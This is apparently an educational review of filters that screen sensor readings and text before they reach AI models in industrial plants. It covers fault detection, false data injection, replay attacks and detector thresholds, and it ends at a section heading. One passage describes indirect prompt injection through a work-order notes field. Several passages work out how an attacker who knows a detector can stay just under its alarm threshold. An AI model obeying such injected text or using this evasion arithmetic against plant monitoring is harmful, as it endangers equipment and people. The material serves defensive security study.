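# Filtering sensor data and prompts before they reach an AI model in industrial control systems

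## Where inputs enter an AI model in an industrial plant, and what a filter does there

In an industrial plant, an input filter passes, changes, holds or rejects data before it reaches an AI model. The data may be a sensor reading, an operator's typed command, or a document. Plants have reason to check all of these because sensors fail, networks lose or repeat values, people mistype, and attackers can falsify readings or hide instructions in text. Plants were checking sensor readings decades before the current AI models existed. They began to need checks on text when they connected large language models (LLMs), which read and write text and may also operate software tools.

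### Control loops and plant levels

Operational technology (OT) means the computers, controllers and networks that monitor and run physical processes. Its basic unit is the control loop, which NIST, the US standards institute, describes in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). A sensor measures a physical property, such as temperature, and sends the value to a controller. The controller compares it with a target value, called the setpoint, and sends a command to an actuator, such as a valve or motor. The actuator changes the process, the sensor measures the result, and the loop repeats at intervals ranging from milliseconds to minutes.

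In many plants the controller is a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that reads sensors and drives pumps, valves and motors. Refineries and other large continuous plants often use a distributed control system, in which many controllers work as one system. Operators monitor and command the plant through supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) software. In NIST's example, this software collects data from remote sites every 5 or 60 seconds and can send back new setpoints. A database called the historian stores past readings and events. Safety systems are separate from all of these. According to IBM's *What is operational technology (OT)?*, they have dedicated sensors for critical limits and trigger an alarm or a shutdown when a reading crosses one.

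Engineers commonly sort this equipment with the Purdue model, a scheme from the 1990s that assigns each device and network a level according to its distance from the physical process.

| Level | Equipment | Typical AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Source of data for predictive models |
| 1 | PLCs and other local controllers | Small pre-trained models, for example for local anomaly detection |
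| 2 | SCADA, distributed control systems, operator screens | Predictive models that look for early signs of equipment trouble |
| 3 | Historian, site-wide production systems | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
| 4–5 | Business networks | LLMs and AI agents, sometimes working on exported plant data |

The right-hand column follows *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published with eight partner agencies. The document places predictive models mostly at levels 0 to 3 and LLMs at levels 4 and 5.

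That division is already loosening. Honeywell (2026) began selling an AI control-room assistant in March, after pilots at Chevron and TotalEnergies. According to IoT M2M Council's *Honeywell launches AI control room assistant*, the product uses LLMs and works with the company's level 2 distributed control system. It advises staff, and in the pilots it predicted alarms five to ten minutes ahead on average. Joo and Kim (2026), in *Narrow and Deep*, gave LLM agents more authority by letting them change setpoints on a working air-handling plant that supplies very dry air to a test chamber. The agents brought the controlled variable into its target band in 12 of 14 live runs. The LLM assistant at that plant runs on a server beside the equipment, which logs every measured point about every 15 seconds.

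### A tank with two AI models

For example, a water tank might have a floor area of 10 square metres, a sensor that reports the water level once a second, and meters that measure the flow in and out. If 30 litres enter and 20 leave each second, the tank gains 10 litres, or 0.01 cubic metres, a second. The level then rises by 0.01 ÷ 10 = 0.001 metres, or one millimetre, each second, which adds up to 6 centimetres in a minute.

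A predictive model takes the three streams of numbers and recommends a speed for the pump that fills the tank. An LLM assistant answers operators' questions, reads work orders and can propose a new setpoint for the level. A PLC runs the pump, and a separate float switch cuts the pump's power when the tank is nearly full. The switch is an interlock, a safeguard built into the plant that blocks an action in certain conditions.

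### Numbers from sensors

A strange water level reading has three possible explanations, which *Distinguishing Process Change, Instrument Fault and Data-Path Corruption in Streaming Telemetry* (Klymenko, 2026) treats as one problem. The level may have changed, in which case operators should act on the process. The instrument may be failing and need maintenance. Or something between the instrument and the software may have replaced, repeated, zeroed or lost the value, in which case staff should repair the data path and distrust the data from that period. A wrong diagnosis can send a technician to a working sensor or lead staff to discard the record of a real leak.

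Instrument faults have standard names. *Development of FDD-ON* (2026), a vocabulary for faults in ventilation systems, defines bias as a persistent deviation from the true value, drift as a deviation that grows over time, and freeze as a reading that stays constant while the true value changes. *Fault detection and diagnosis of the wastewater nitrate and nitrite sensors* adds wrong gain, where the sensor amplifies the signal incorrectly, and loss of accuracy, where the error is random.

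Drift can also mean a change in the process itself. As pumps wear and recipes change, accurate readings stop resembling the data the model was trained on. A filter with limits based on last year's operation may then flag correct readings.

In false data injection, an attacker replaces true sensor readings with chosen values. Xue, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Detection Framework for Faults and Integrity Attacks in Cyber-Physical Control Systems*, distinguish faults, which come from wear and natural failure, from false data that an attacker designs to get past the fault detector, for instance by replaying readings recorded during a quiet period. Faults and attacks can also occur together. *Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems* (2026) warns that they often have similar effects and can mask each other. Measurements alone may therefore not be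 enough to identify the cause, and Ahsan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks*, combine them with computer logs to tell the two apart.

The harm a bad reading does depends on the model that receives it. In *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026) used four recorded datasets, including a wind turbine's SCADA records, and corrupted the inputs of forecasting models with eight simulated faults, including drift, noise, stuck values, gaps and distorted timing. They left the quantity to be forecast untouched, so any extra error came from the input. For each fault, they divided the squared error on corrupted inputs by the squared error on clean ones. On the turbine data, two models slightly beat a third when the inputs were clean, but the third had the lowest error when each model faced its worst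 fault. A plant that chooses a model by its accuracy on clean data may therefore pick one that depends heavily on the filter in front of it.

Bad readings can also enter during training. *Challenges in the Development of Soft Sensors for Bioprocesses*, a review of models that estimate hard-to-measure quantities from easier measurements, notes that faults in historical data can distort the model's coefficients as well as its later predictions. A filter added only at deployment cannot correct those coefficients.

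### Commands from people

An operator might ask the tank's assistant to raise the level to 2.5 metres. Ordinary errors in such a request include a misplaced decimal point, a wrong unit or the wrong tank name. The filter can also become outdated over time, much as a sensor drifts, if staff rename equipment or revise limits without updating the filter's lists. Someone with a stolen account could deliberately misuse the assistant, as could an authorised user trying to get around a restriction.

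Whether a command is dangerous often depends on the machine state, meaning current equipment values such as tank level or door position. "Start the pump" is routine when the tank is half empty but a mistake when it is nearly full, so a filter that judges commands needs the machine state as well as the wording.

Commands also reach the equipment by other routes. At Joo and Kim's plant, operators change setpoints through the supervisory software or a web page. The plant's records include a real incident in which a sweep of setpoint changes came from outside the agent's server. Those changes would not have passed through a filter on the assistant's chat window.

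### Text that the model reads

The text path carries manuals, work orders, operating logs and sensor values that software has turned into sentences. *AssetOpsBench* (2025), a test of AI agents for industrial maintenance, for example, pairs 2.3 million sensor readings from chillers and air-handling units with 4,200 work orders from 11 years. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) presents a design in which software translates observed plant data into annotated events for LLM agents, and other software carries the agents' commands back to the control modules. *From Detection to Action* (2026) describes an earlier heating and cooling experiment in which an LLM received the control objective, some examples and the current readings in its prompt, and replied with a thermostat or fan setting.

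Turning sensor readings into sentences can hide a fault. If the tank's level sensor freezes, the assistant may receive a sentence reporting a steady level of 1.80 metres, without the second-by-second readings that showed the freeze. A filter should therefore check the readings before they are turned into text.

Documents can also be misleading, incomplete or out of date. Joo and Kim built one of their tests around a humidity point whose label suggests the wrong location. In their plant, a dew-point sensor inside the chamber reads high and the staff do not rely on it, but an LLM can only know this if someone has written it down. The plant's journal recorded lessons from four incidents, but two of those lessons were never added to the structured description that the agents received. With that description, the models avoided the most plausible misreading of each task about 20 percentage points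 more often, and false text could presumably make such misreadings more likely.

Falsified text can give the model instructions, which a falsified number cannot do. Prompt injection is text placed in a model's input so that the model follows an attacker's instruction. It is indirect when the text arrives inside a document, log or web page. For example, an attacker could write an instruction into the notes field of a work order, which the tank's assistant later reads for an operator who has typed nothing suspicious. An LLM receives its task and the material it reads as one stream of text, and nothing in that format reliably separates the two. A range check can reject an impossible water level, but it cannot catch an injected instruction because the danger lies in what the words mean.

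### Detectors, filters and output checks

An anomaly detector is a program that scores how far data depart from normal operation and raises an alarm when the score passes a chosen threshold. By itself, it only alerts staff, and the AI model still receives the data. An input filter may use the same score, but it sits in the data's path and controls what the model receives.

Staff can wait for a diagnosis, but the tank's pump model needs some value for the level every second. On simulated data, Klymenko's program detected a disturbance after a median of 3 seconds, but it collects 40 readings, one per second, before it identifies a cause. If the level keeps moving for 240 readings, the program may return "undetermined".

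Detectors and filters are judged by their false positives, recall and precision. A false positive is a harmless input that is flagged or blocked. Recall is the share of real attacks or faults that are flagged, and precision is the share of flagged inputs that are real attacks or faults. Suppose that 100 of the tank's readings are faulty, and the filter flags 90 of them along with 30 sound ones. Its recall is 90 per cent, and its precision is 90 out of 120, or 75 per cent. A stricter threshold usually raises recall but produces more false positives. Each false positive takes up somebody's attention, and one from a filter can also deprive the model of a true reading.

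An output check examines what the model proposes to do. Every command from Joo and Kim's agents passes through a layer of fixed code, which checks whether the agent may change that point at all, whether the value is in the permitted range, and whether a person has recently written a value to the plant. The code then limits the size of each step, the total change per hour and the waiting time between changes. Such a layer would stop a setpoint of 9 metres for a tank 3 metres high, whether it came from a broken sensor, a hidden instruction or the model's own error. But it would let through a wrong value that is within the limits. For example, if the level sensor reads too low, the pump model recommends a higher speed that the layer permits, and the tank fills too far.

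Output checks also vary widely in quality. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) compared five arrangements in a simulated chemical plant, across 20 scenarios with one or more faults. The plant stopped in 18 scenarios with no AI agent, and in 13 when Llama 3.2 3B, a small LLM, chose corrective actions unchecked. Fixed rules on which actions were admissible reduced the number to 7, whereas a second LLM acting as judge raised it to 15. The simulated plant kept 11 independent safety functions that the agents could not bypass, just as the tank keeps its float switch whatever the filters pass or block.

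### Responses to a suspect input

A filter has more choices than letting an input through or blocking it.

| Response | What the model receives | In the tank |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | The input, unchanged | A rise of 1 mm a second that agrees with the flow meters |
| Flag | The input with a warning attached | A level reading marked "uncertain" |
| Substitute | An estimate in place of the input | A level calculated from the last good reading and the two flows |
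| Hold | The last good value, or nothing until someone has looked | The level from ten seconds ago; a work order that waits for a supervisor |
| Reject | A gap | No level for this second; no work order |
| Trigger fallback | Nothing that affects the plant | The PLC keeps to its ordinary program, or an operator sets the pump speed |

Industrial data formats already support some filtering. OPC UA, a standard for exchanging plant data, attaches a status of Good, Uncertain or Bad to each value. OPC Foundation's *Data Access status codes* specifies that a server returns an empty value when the status is Bad. If communication fails and only the last good value remains, the server may return that value as Uncertain. Cognite's *Status codes* describes a stricter default for its industrial data platform, which returns only Good values unless the user asks for others.

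These status labels reflect only the problems that the equipment has recognised, so a convincing false value can arrive marked Good. Cognite's platform also treats a value with no status as Good. OPC UA has a Good code for a value that someone has forced by hand after disconnecting the input, and software has to check the timestamps to find out whether a reading is stale.

The filter's response can also do damage. If it holds the last good level, the pump model receives an unchanging value, as it would from a frozen sensor. If it rejects readings, the model receives gaps. Windmann and colleagues tested both frozen sensors and gaps as faults. On two of their four datasets, electricity transformers and road traffic, these tended to hurt forecasts more than the other faults tested. With a net inflow of 10 litres a second, a level held for one minute is wrong by 6 centimetres. An estimate from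 the flow meters would follow the rise, if the meters are working properly. Klymenko's program replaces an isolated outlier with the median of the last 11 readings and records the rejected value so that staff can look it up.

Fallback means returning to conventional automation or manual control when operators cannot trust the model or its inputs. It removes the model's influence altogether. It works only if the PLC's ordinary program still suits the process and someone on shift can still run the pump by hand.

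For text, a filter can rarely calculate a substitute. It can cut a suspect paragraph from a work order or hold the whole order for a person to read. Until that person has read a held order, the assistant advises on the job without its contents.

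## Theory: how sensor checks decide, and which false readings they cannot see

A filter can check a tank's level reading only by comparing it with other information, such as limits set by engineers, earlier readings, other sensors, or a calculation of what the level should be. A false reading that agrees with all the information the filter uses gets through, however large the error. Sensor checks differ mainly in how much information they compare, and so in how much an attacker has to know and control to get past them.

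### Range, rate and stuck-value checks

The simplest check compares a reading with fixed limits. If a tank is 3 metres high, a level of 3.4 metres is impossible, and the filter can reject it without any other information about the plant.

A rate-of-change check compares each reading with the one before. Suppose the pump can deliver at most 60 litres a second, which raises the level by 6 millimetres a second when the outlet is shut. A jump of 20 centimetres between two readings then cannot be a real change in the water level. But engineers must set the limit well above 6 millimetres, because ripples and electrical noise can move a reading by a centimetre or more when the level hasn't changed.

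A stuck-value check flags a sensor whose readings change too little. A noisy sensor that reports exactly 1.80 metres thirty times in a row has probably frozen. How long the check should wait before flagging a sensor depends on the instrument. A working sensor that rounds to whole centimetres will repeat the same reading for ten seconds while the level rises by a millimetre a second.

These checks need no model of the process and almost no computing power, and they catch crude faults such as a broken wire or a wrong unit. But someone falsifying the data can pass all of them with any smooth, slightly noisy series of levels between 0 and 3 metres.

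### Redundant sensors and mass balance

If two level sensors in the tank differ by 20 centimetres, at least one is wrong, but the filter cannot tell which. With three sensors, it can use the middle value, so a single bad reading cannot pull the result outside the range of the other two. But if two false readings agree, the middle value will be false. This can happen without an attacker if the sensors share a source of error, such as foam on the water or a faulty network device that carries all three values.

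Plants also contain unplanned redundancy. Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, recorded network traffic at a large US water facility and found 4,310 pairs of signals with a significant correlation. They built a model that predicts a signal from its own past values and those of a closely correlated signal. If an attacker controlled only one of the two signals, this model left less room for false values than a model of the signal alone.

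Physical laws connect different kinds of measurement. For the tank, conservation of mass gives:

level(t) = level(t−1) + (inflow − outflow) ÷ floor area

Urbina and colleagues used the same equation for a tank in a room-sized water treatment plant built for experiments. If the example tank is filling at 1 millimetre a second and its level sensor gets stuck, the reading will be 6 centimetres below the predicted level after a minute, even though it is well within range and never jumps.

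The equation does not show which measurement is at fault. A frozen level sensor, an inflow meter that reads too high and a leak in the tank wall all produce a mismatch in the same direction.

### Residuals and thresholds

The mismatch between a reading and its prediction is the residual:

r(t) = y(t) − ŷ(t)

Here y(t) is the reading at time t and ŷ(t) is the predicted value. The simplest test raises an alarm whenever the size of the residual, |r(t)|, exceeds a threshold. Suppose that in normal operation the tank's residual varies randomly around zero with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre, so about two-thirds of residuals are smaller than 1 centimetre in size. If the noise follows the normal distribution (the bell curve), a threshold of 4 centimetres gives a false alarm about once in 16,000 readings, or roughly every four and a half hours.

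A plant has many sensors, and their residuals differ in size and tend to move together. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Detection Fail?*, combine them into one score based on the Mahalanobis distance, a standard measure of how unusual a set of values is:

e(t) = ½ (r(t) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (r(t) − μ), with an alarm when e(t) > τ

In this formula, r(t) is the list of all residuals at time t, and μ is their average in normal operation. Σ is their covariance matrix, a table of how much each residual varies and how closely each pair moves together. The threshold τ might be the value that 99 per cent of normal scores stay below.

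For example, the tank might have two level sensors side by side. Each residual has a standard deviation of 1 centimetre, and the correlation between them is 0.9 because ripples move both readings at once. The score is 2.1 if both sensors read 2 centimetres high, but 40 if one reads 2 centimetres high and the other 2 centimetres low. With normally distributed noise, 99 per cent of scores in normal operation are below 4.6, so only the second case raises an alarm. A separate check on each sensor would treat the two cases alike.

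The score is reliable only while μ and Σ still describe the plant, and they can go out of date. On one recorded dataset, Shi and colleagues found that with four of the five detectors, thresholds of this kind flagged about four-fifths of later normal readings. Engineers can recalculate μ and Σ from recent data, but if that data contains an attack, the filter's definition of normal will include the attack.

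### Adding up small residuals

A single-reading test has no memory. A residual of 3 centimetres that lasts all day never crosses a threshold of 4, although random noise would hardly ever produce such a run. The cumulative-sum test, often called CUSUM, adds up the residuals instead:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + |r(t)| − k), with an alarm when S(t) > h

Subtracting the allowance k at every reading keeps ordinary noise from building up, and h is the alarm threshold. For the tank, let k be 1.5 centimetres and h 10 centimetres. In normal operation |r| averages 0.8 centimetres, so the sum tends to lose 0.7 at each reading and stays near zero. If a fault holds the residual at 3 centimetres, the sum gains 1.5 at each reading. It reaches 9 after six readings and 10.5 after seven, which raises the alarm.

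Now suppose that an attacker lowers the reported level by a further centimetre at every reading. Whether the test responds depends on where each prediction starts. Many models start from the last received reading, so for the tank:

ŷ(t) = y(t−1) + 0.1 cm

That last reading includes all the earlier falsification. At the thirtieth reading, the reported level is 30 centimetres too low, but the prediction started from a value that was 29 centimetres too low. The residual therefore contains only the newest centimetre of falsification, plus noise.

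The noise sometimes adds to that centimetre and sometimes offsets it. For normally distributed noise, the average size of the residual is √(2/π) × e^(−1/2) + (1 − 2Φ(−1)) = 0.484 + 0.683, or about 1.17 centimetres, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is below the allowance of 1.5, so the sum keeps falling back towards zero. After a minute the reported level is 60 centimetres too low, and the pump model, which uses that level, recommends more water.

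The filter can instead use an independent flow balance. It starts from a level that staff have verified and adds the metered net flow each second, without using any later level reading. The residual then contains the whole accumulated falsification, which grows from 1 centimetre to 2, then 3. Without noise, the sum runs 0, 0.5, 2, 4.5, 8, 12.5, and the alarm comes at the sixth reading, when the reported level is wrong by 6 centimetres.

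An attacker who also controls the flow meters could try to make their readings agree with the false level. But the reported level is falling by 0.9 centimetres a second, which in a tank of 10 square metres means a net loss of 90 litres a second. With an inflow of 30 litres a second, the outflow meter would have to show 120 instead of 20, and a simple range check on that meter could reject the value. If the reported level drifted more slowly, the false outflow reading could be closer to the true one and less noticeable.

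Meter errors also accumulate in the flow balance. If the inflow meter reads 1 per cent high, the calculated level rises about 11 centimetres an hour too fast, and the cumulative sum raises a false alarm within about ten minutes. The filter therefore has to correct the balance occasionally using level readings. This is commonly done with a Kalman filter, which combines each prediction with the new reading and gives less weight to the noisier of the two. If the level readings are being slowly falsified, each correction carries some of that error back into the prediction.

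### Learned models of normal operation

Most equipment has no equation as simple as the tank's. Engineers can instead train a model on recordings of normal operation. Shi and colleagues compare several designs for such models. A forecasting model predicts the next readings from recent ones. A reconstruction model compresses the readings into fewer numbers and rebuilds them. If the result is a poor match for the original readings, that suggests a pattern that was missing from the training data. A model with a sensor graph learns which sensors carry information about which others and uses those links in its predictions.

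All of these produce residuals, which are scored and compared with a threshold as before. The tank's false drift is a problem for them too. A forecasting model that takes received readings as input starts from falsified values, just as the simple equation does.

Reconstruction has a further weakness, according to Kreso, Tarif and colleagues (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems*. Training rewards the model for rebuilding its input accurately, so it may also rebuild a small falsification that resembles normal noise, and the residual stays small. Their own method uses a linear model with a Kalman filter and compares the last 60 residuals, as a group, with those from normal operation. For a single sensor, their formula reduces to:

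D = ½ [ s²/σ² + m²/σ² − 1 − ln(s²/σ²) ]

Here m and s are the average and standard deviation of the 60 residuals, and σ is the normal standard deviation. D is zero when the group matches normal operation exactly. It grows if the average shifts or if the spread becomes larger or smaller. The version for many sensors includes the correlations between them, so it can respond when two sensors' readings stop moving together even though each looks normal by itself.

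On the tank, this score would catch the drift that the cumulative sum missed. The cumulative sum uses |r|, which discards the sign of the residual, but 60 residuals that average a centimetre in the same direction are very unlikely to be noise. With normally distributed noise, D exceeds 0.08 in only about 1 per cent of normal windows, and it reaches 0.5 when every reading in the window has the false drift. The alarm would sound after a little over 20 false readings, when the level is already wrong by more than 20 centimetres. An attacker who knew the threshold could avoid the alarm by keeping the drift just under 0.4 centimetres per reading, which still adds up to about 23 centimetres in a minute.

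A falsification can be too small for any method of this kind to detect. Kreso and colleagues tested on WADI, a dataset recorded from a water distribution testbed. Three of its 15 attacks stay within one standard deviation of the normal noise, which they argue limits the recall of every detector that learns without labelled attacks.

### False measurements that satisfy every equation

*False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2009) describes falsifications that, unlike those in the cases so far, leave no trace in the residual. The longer journal version (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2011) gives the proof and its conditions.

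The operators of a power grid cannot measure everything they need to know, so they estimate it from meters. In the simplified "DC" model of a grid, the relation is linear:

z = Hx + e

The list z contains the m meter readings, x contains the n unknown state variables (usually the voltage angles), and e contains the meter errors. The matrix H describes how each reading depends on the state, and it follows from the layout of the grid and the electrical properties of its lines. There are at least as many meters as unknowns. The control centre computes the estimate x̂ that fits the readings best, giving accurate meters more weight:

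x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

W is the table of weights. The control centre then checks the length of the residual, ‖z − Hx̂‖. If it exceeds a threshold, at least one measurement is presumably bad.

Suppose an attacker adds a list of false amounts, a, to the readings and chooses it so that a = Hc for some list c. Putting z + Hc into the formula for the estimate gives x̂ + c, because (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWH cancels out. The new residual is:

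(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

This equals the residual of the true readings, so if those passed the check, the false ones pass too, and the estimate is wrong by c. The attacker can make c as large as they like, whatever the threshold, because the check tests only whether the readings fit some possible state of the grid, and the false ones do.

A pipe junction is a smaller example of the same thing. Pipes A and B join to form pipe C, and the meters on A, B and C read 30, 20 and 50 litres a second. There are three meters but only two unknowns, the flows in A and B. If an attacker changes A's reading to 35, the readings no longer add up, and the residual has a length of about 2.9 litres a second. If the attacker also changes C's reading to 55, the readings add up again and the residual is zero.

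An attacker must know H to carry out this kind of undetectable attack. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong requirement. The layout of a grid changes often with maintenance and outages, and normally only the control centre has the current version. The attacker must also be able to change the right meters, many of which are in protected substations.

Liu and colleagues proved that an attacker who controls any set of more than m − n meters, where m is the number of meters and n the number of unknowns, can always find such a falsification. At the pipe junction m − n is 1, so any two meters are enough. In a large grid, a well-chosen set can be far smaller. In simulations of a standard test grid with 1,122 meters, ten meters were usually enough to put a chosen error into one state variable.

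Protecting some of the meters can prevent undetectable falsification. A protected meter's entry in a must be zero, which restricts c. If the meters on A and B are protected at the pipe junction, both entries of c must be zero, so no undetectable falsification is possible. The protected meters must be enough to determine the whole state on their own, which takes at least n of them. Meters that duplicate each other do not help. At the junction, protecting two meters on pipe A would still let an attacker change B and C together.

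The result holds exactly only in the DC model. Real power flows follow nonlinear equations, and Liu and colleagues expect the attack to have less effect on large grids, where the linear approximation is poorer. They add that experienced operators may notice an implausible state that the software accepts. The argument still applies well beyond power grids, because any filter that tests only whether readings are consistent with one another will pass false readings that are consistent.

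### Replayed readings and secret control signals

An attacker can produce consistent false readings without knowing any equations, by recording real readings and replaying them. Mo and Sinopoli (2009), in *Secure control against replay attacks*, analysed an attacker who records the sensors while the plant runs steadily, then repeats the recording while sending harmful commands. According to *Dynamic Watermarking* (2016), the Stuxnet worm looped 21 seconds of sensor values in this way.

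Replayed readings have the same statistics as live ones because they were recorded live. The plant's prediction may not match the recording when the replay begins, but in many control systems this mismatch fades. *Active Detection against Replay Attack*, a survey of defences by Liu, Mo and Johansson, gives the condition for this, which depends on a matrix that combines the plant, the controller and the Kalman filter. If the matrix is stable, the mismatch dies out and the chance of an alarm during the replay falls to the ordinary false-alarm rate. If it is unstable, the mismatch grows and the test is certain to detect the replay eventually.

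For the stable case, Mo and Sinopoli proposed adding a small random signal to the control input, later called a watermark:

u(t) = u*(t) + Δu(t)

The term u*(t) is the command that the controller would have sent anyway, and Δu(t) is a random amount with an average of zero, which the attacker does not know. Live readings respond to it. Recorded readings respond to whatever random amounts the controller sent on the day of the recording. The detector knows the current amounts, so it expects a response that the recording does not contain. With m sensors, the average of the detector's squared and weighted residual is m in normal operation. During a replay it rises to:

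m + 2 tr(CᵀP⁻¹CU)

Here C describes how the sensors measure the state, and P is the normal covariance of the residuals. U measures how far the watermark spreads through the process, and "tr" is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

The watermark makes control worse, since the controller now deliberately departs from its best command. The usual measure of control cost, J, adds the squared deviations from target to the squared control effort, and the watermark raises it by:

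ΔJ = tr[(V + BᵀSB)Q]

Q is the covariance of the random signal, V penalizes control effort, B describes how commands move the process, and S penalizes the deviations that follow. The gain in detection and the total penalty are both proportional to the signal's variance. Designers can still choose which actuators to disturb, and Liu, Mo and Johansson report that putting all the randomness into one particular combination of actuators can always achieve the best result.

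In the tank, the controller might vary the pump's flow at random by up to 5 litres a second. If the flow changes every second, the level moves by at most an extra half millimetre between readings, and the 1 centimetre of noise hides it. Holding each random offset for a minute moves the level by as much as 3 centimetres, which a detector could recognise much sooner. But the level then varies by several centimetres solely for the sake of security. A filter that receives only sensor readings cannot use a watermark, because the check also requires the offsets the controller added.

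Researchers have extended the idea to other kinds of false sensor readings. In *Secure Control of Networked Cyber-Physical Systems*, Satchidanandan and Kumar show that if the random signal is added at the actuator and kept secret from the sensor, a malicious sensor cannot significantly distort its readings without being detected. However, the survey by Liu, Mo and Johansson cites work in which a stronger attacker defeats the basic scheme, and it notes that most designs need precise knowledge of the plant, which can be expensive to obtain.

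Other proposals avoid the loss of control quality. Ferrari and Teixeira's *Detection and Isolation of Replay Attacks through Sensor Watermarking* (2017) proposes watermarking each sensor's output separately. The receiving end removes the watermark before the controller uses the value, so the process is not disturbed, and a watermark that does not match indicates which sensor is affected. *Secure networked control systems against replay attacks without injecting authentication noise* (2015) proposes checking the frequency content of the signals for signs of a replay, which adds nothing to the control input.

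### Judging a detector by the harm it allows

Detectors are usually scored by the share of attacks they catch. Urbina and colleagues argued that this share means little against an attacker who knows the detector, because such an attacker always stays just below the alarm threshold. The share caught is then zero at every threshold, for good and bad detectors alike. The researchers proposed measuring instead how far an undetected attacker can push the process in a given time and how long staff can expect to wait between false alarms. With a better detector, the attacker can push the process less far for the same time between false alarms.

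The tank shows how much detectors can differ on this measure. An attacker who knows the prediction and can replace each level reading with an exact value can make every residual reach the threshold without triggering the single-reading test. With the cumulative sum, the attacker can avoid an alarm only if the residuals over t readings add up to at most h + k × t.

| Test | Largest hidden error in one minute, if predictions start from the last received reading | The same, with an independent flow balance |
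|---|---|---|
| Single reading, threshold 4 cm | 240 cm | 4 cm |
| Cumulative sum, k = 1.5 cm, h = 10 cm | 100 cm | 11.5 cm for one reading, or 1.5 cm indefinitely |

The flow balance column assumes perfect flow meters that the attacker cannot tamper with. Under that assumption, an independent prediction helps far more than a better test. With purely random noise, the cumulative sum at these settings would almost never raise a false alarm, whereas the single-reading test raises several a day. In the worst cell of the table, the ordinary range check would still help, because a tank holding 1.8 metres of water cannot lose 2.4 metres.

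In their testbed, Urbina and colleagues let an attacker report a tank level that rose more slowly than the real one, so that the PLC would close the inlet too late. Water spilled once the real level was more than 30 centimetres above the reported one. They ran 20 undetected attacks that lasted 40 minutes on average. The single-reading test prevented overflow only at thresholds so tight that it produced many false alarms. The cumulative sum prevented overflow with an average of 170 minutes between false alarms, though that average comes from eight hours of attack-free operation, or only about three alarms. The cumulative sum also outperformed the single-reading test on the data from the water facility and in simulations of grid frequency. At the time, most published detectors tested each reading by itself.

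The same team's experiments on acidity show how an easy test can mislead. Their first linear model of the water's pH, combined with a cumulative sum, caught every attack they tried. They then gave the attacker full knowledge of the detector. Against a more detailed linear model, the attacker needed less than three minutes to push the pH below 5, where the acid damages the plant's membranes. Against the best nonlinear model, this took more than five minutes. Given enough time, the attacker succeeded against every model, so the better model helped by giving staff or another safeguard more time to act.

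Assuming that an attacker has complete knowledge is pessimistic, and a real attacker would probably have to be more cautious. The assumption is useful to a plant choosing a threshold because the resulting limit on harm does not depend on guessing what attackers will try. The limit does depend on the attacker controlling only part of the plant, since Urbina and colleagues note that someone who controls all the sensors and actuators can keep the residual at zero and drive the process anywhere. False alarms and harm are also hard to measure in one place, because recordings from a working plant give the most realistic false alarms, but nobody can safely attack that plant to measure the harm.

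More recently, Das, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2025), in *Algorithmic detection of false data injection attacks in cyber-physical systems*, reach a similar limit with a different method, which compares the current state of a linear system with a weighted average of its recent past. The method assumes no particular attack strategy and needs only an upper bound on the noise. They prove that false positives are rare if the attacker acts intermittently. They also prove that missed attacks are rare if the attack has at least a certain energy, but this guarantee does not cover attacks below that energy.

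### Finding the compromised sensor after an alarm

An alarm on a combined residual shows that something is wrong but not which sensor to stop using. If the filter ignores every sensor, the AI model has to rely on predictions that drift. *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (Andersson and Dán, 2026) proposes a way to narrow down which sensor to ignore.

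The method starts from a map of which sensors contribute to which estimates. For example, a position estimate might combine a wheel sensor and a camera, while an angle estimate uses only the camera. If there is an alarm for position but not for angle, the wheel sensor is more likely to be under attack. The software keeps a probability of attack for each sensor and updates it with Bayes' rule after every set of alarms, allowing for false alarms and missed attacks. It switches off sensors whose probability of attack is too high and recalculates recent estimates without them.

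When the probability for a sensor is in an uncertain middle range, the software can use a control command to test the sensor. It first estimates the current state with and without the suspect sensor. Then it chooses a command for which the two estimates predict clearly different next readings. The command must keep the system safe whichever estimate is right. The next reading then favours one of the estimates.

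Andersson and Dán tested this on a simulated cart that balances a pole using a wheel sensor, a camera and a motion sensor. They ran 50 simulations of each attack scenario and counted how often the pole fell. In the longer attacks, every comparison method failed every time, including one that ignored all sensors after an alarm and received a signal when the attack ended. Their method failed much less often. Probing helped most when several sensors were attacked. In one scenario, the version without probing kept classing the wheel sensor as suspect after the attack had moved entirely to the motion sensor, while the version with probing stopped doing so sooner.

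The cart is very different from a factory, and the probing step would not work on the water tank, because it relies on a command having different effects in different states. Ten extra litres raise the level of a straight-sided tank by one millimetre whether the tank is nearly empty or nearly full, so no pump command can distinguish a true level from a false one in this way. In a tank that widens towards the top, the same ten litres would raise a low level more than a high one, so a probe could tell the two apart if the sensor were precise enough. The method also assumes that the attacker cannot alter the control commands.

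A sensor check can also estimate the falsification and subtract it. *A Data-Driven Framework for Online Mitigation of False Data Injection Signals* (Lari, 2025) treats the gap between forecast and reading as the injected signal and uses it to correct the control commands. The paper tests this method on simulated mobile robots. If the gap comes from a real change in the process, the correction would remove true information.

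Any automatic response therefore needs to be tested for what happens when the alarm is false. Urbina and colleagues describe earlier work in which a controller stopped using its sensor readings after an alarm and ran on predictions alone. The earlier researchers checked that switching to predictions after a false alarm could never drive the plant into an unsafe state, but they did not count false alarms.

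## The cost of false alarms: arithmetic and operating limits

Because nearly all the readings that reach a filter are genuine, even a filter that is seldom wrong about any single reading can raise more false alarms than real ones. Whether a plant can tolerate the false alarms depends on the consequences of each one and on how many other alarms its operators already receive.

### Precision and the base rate

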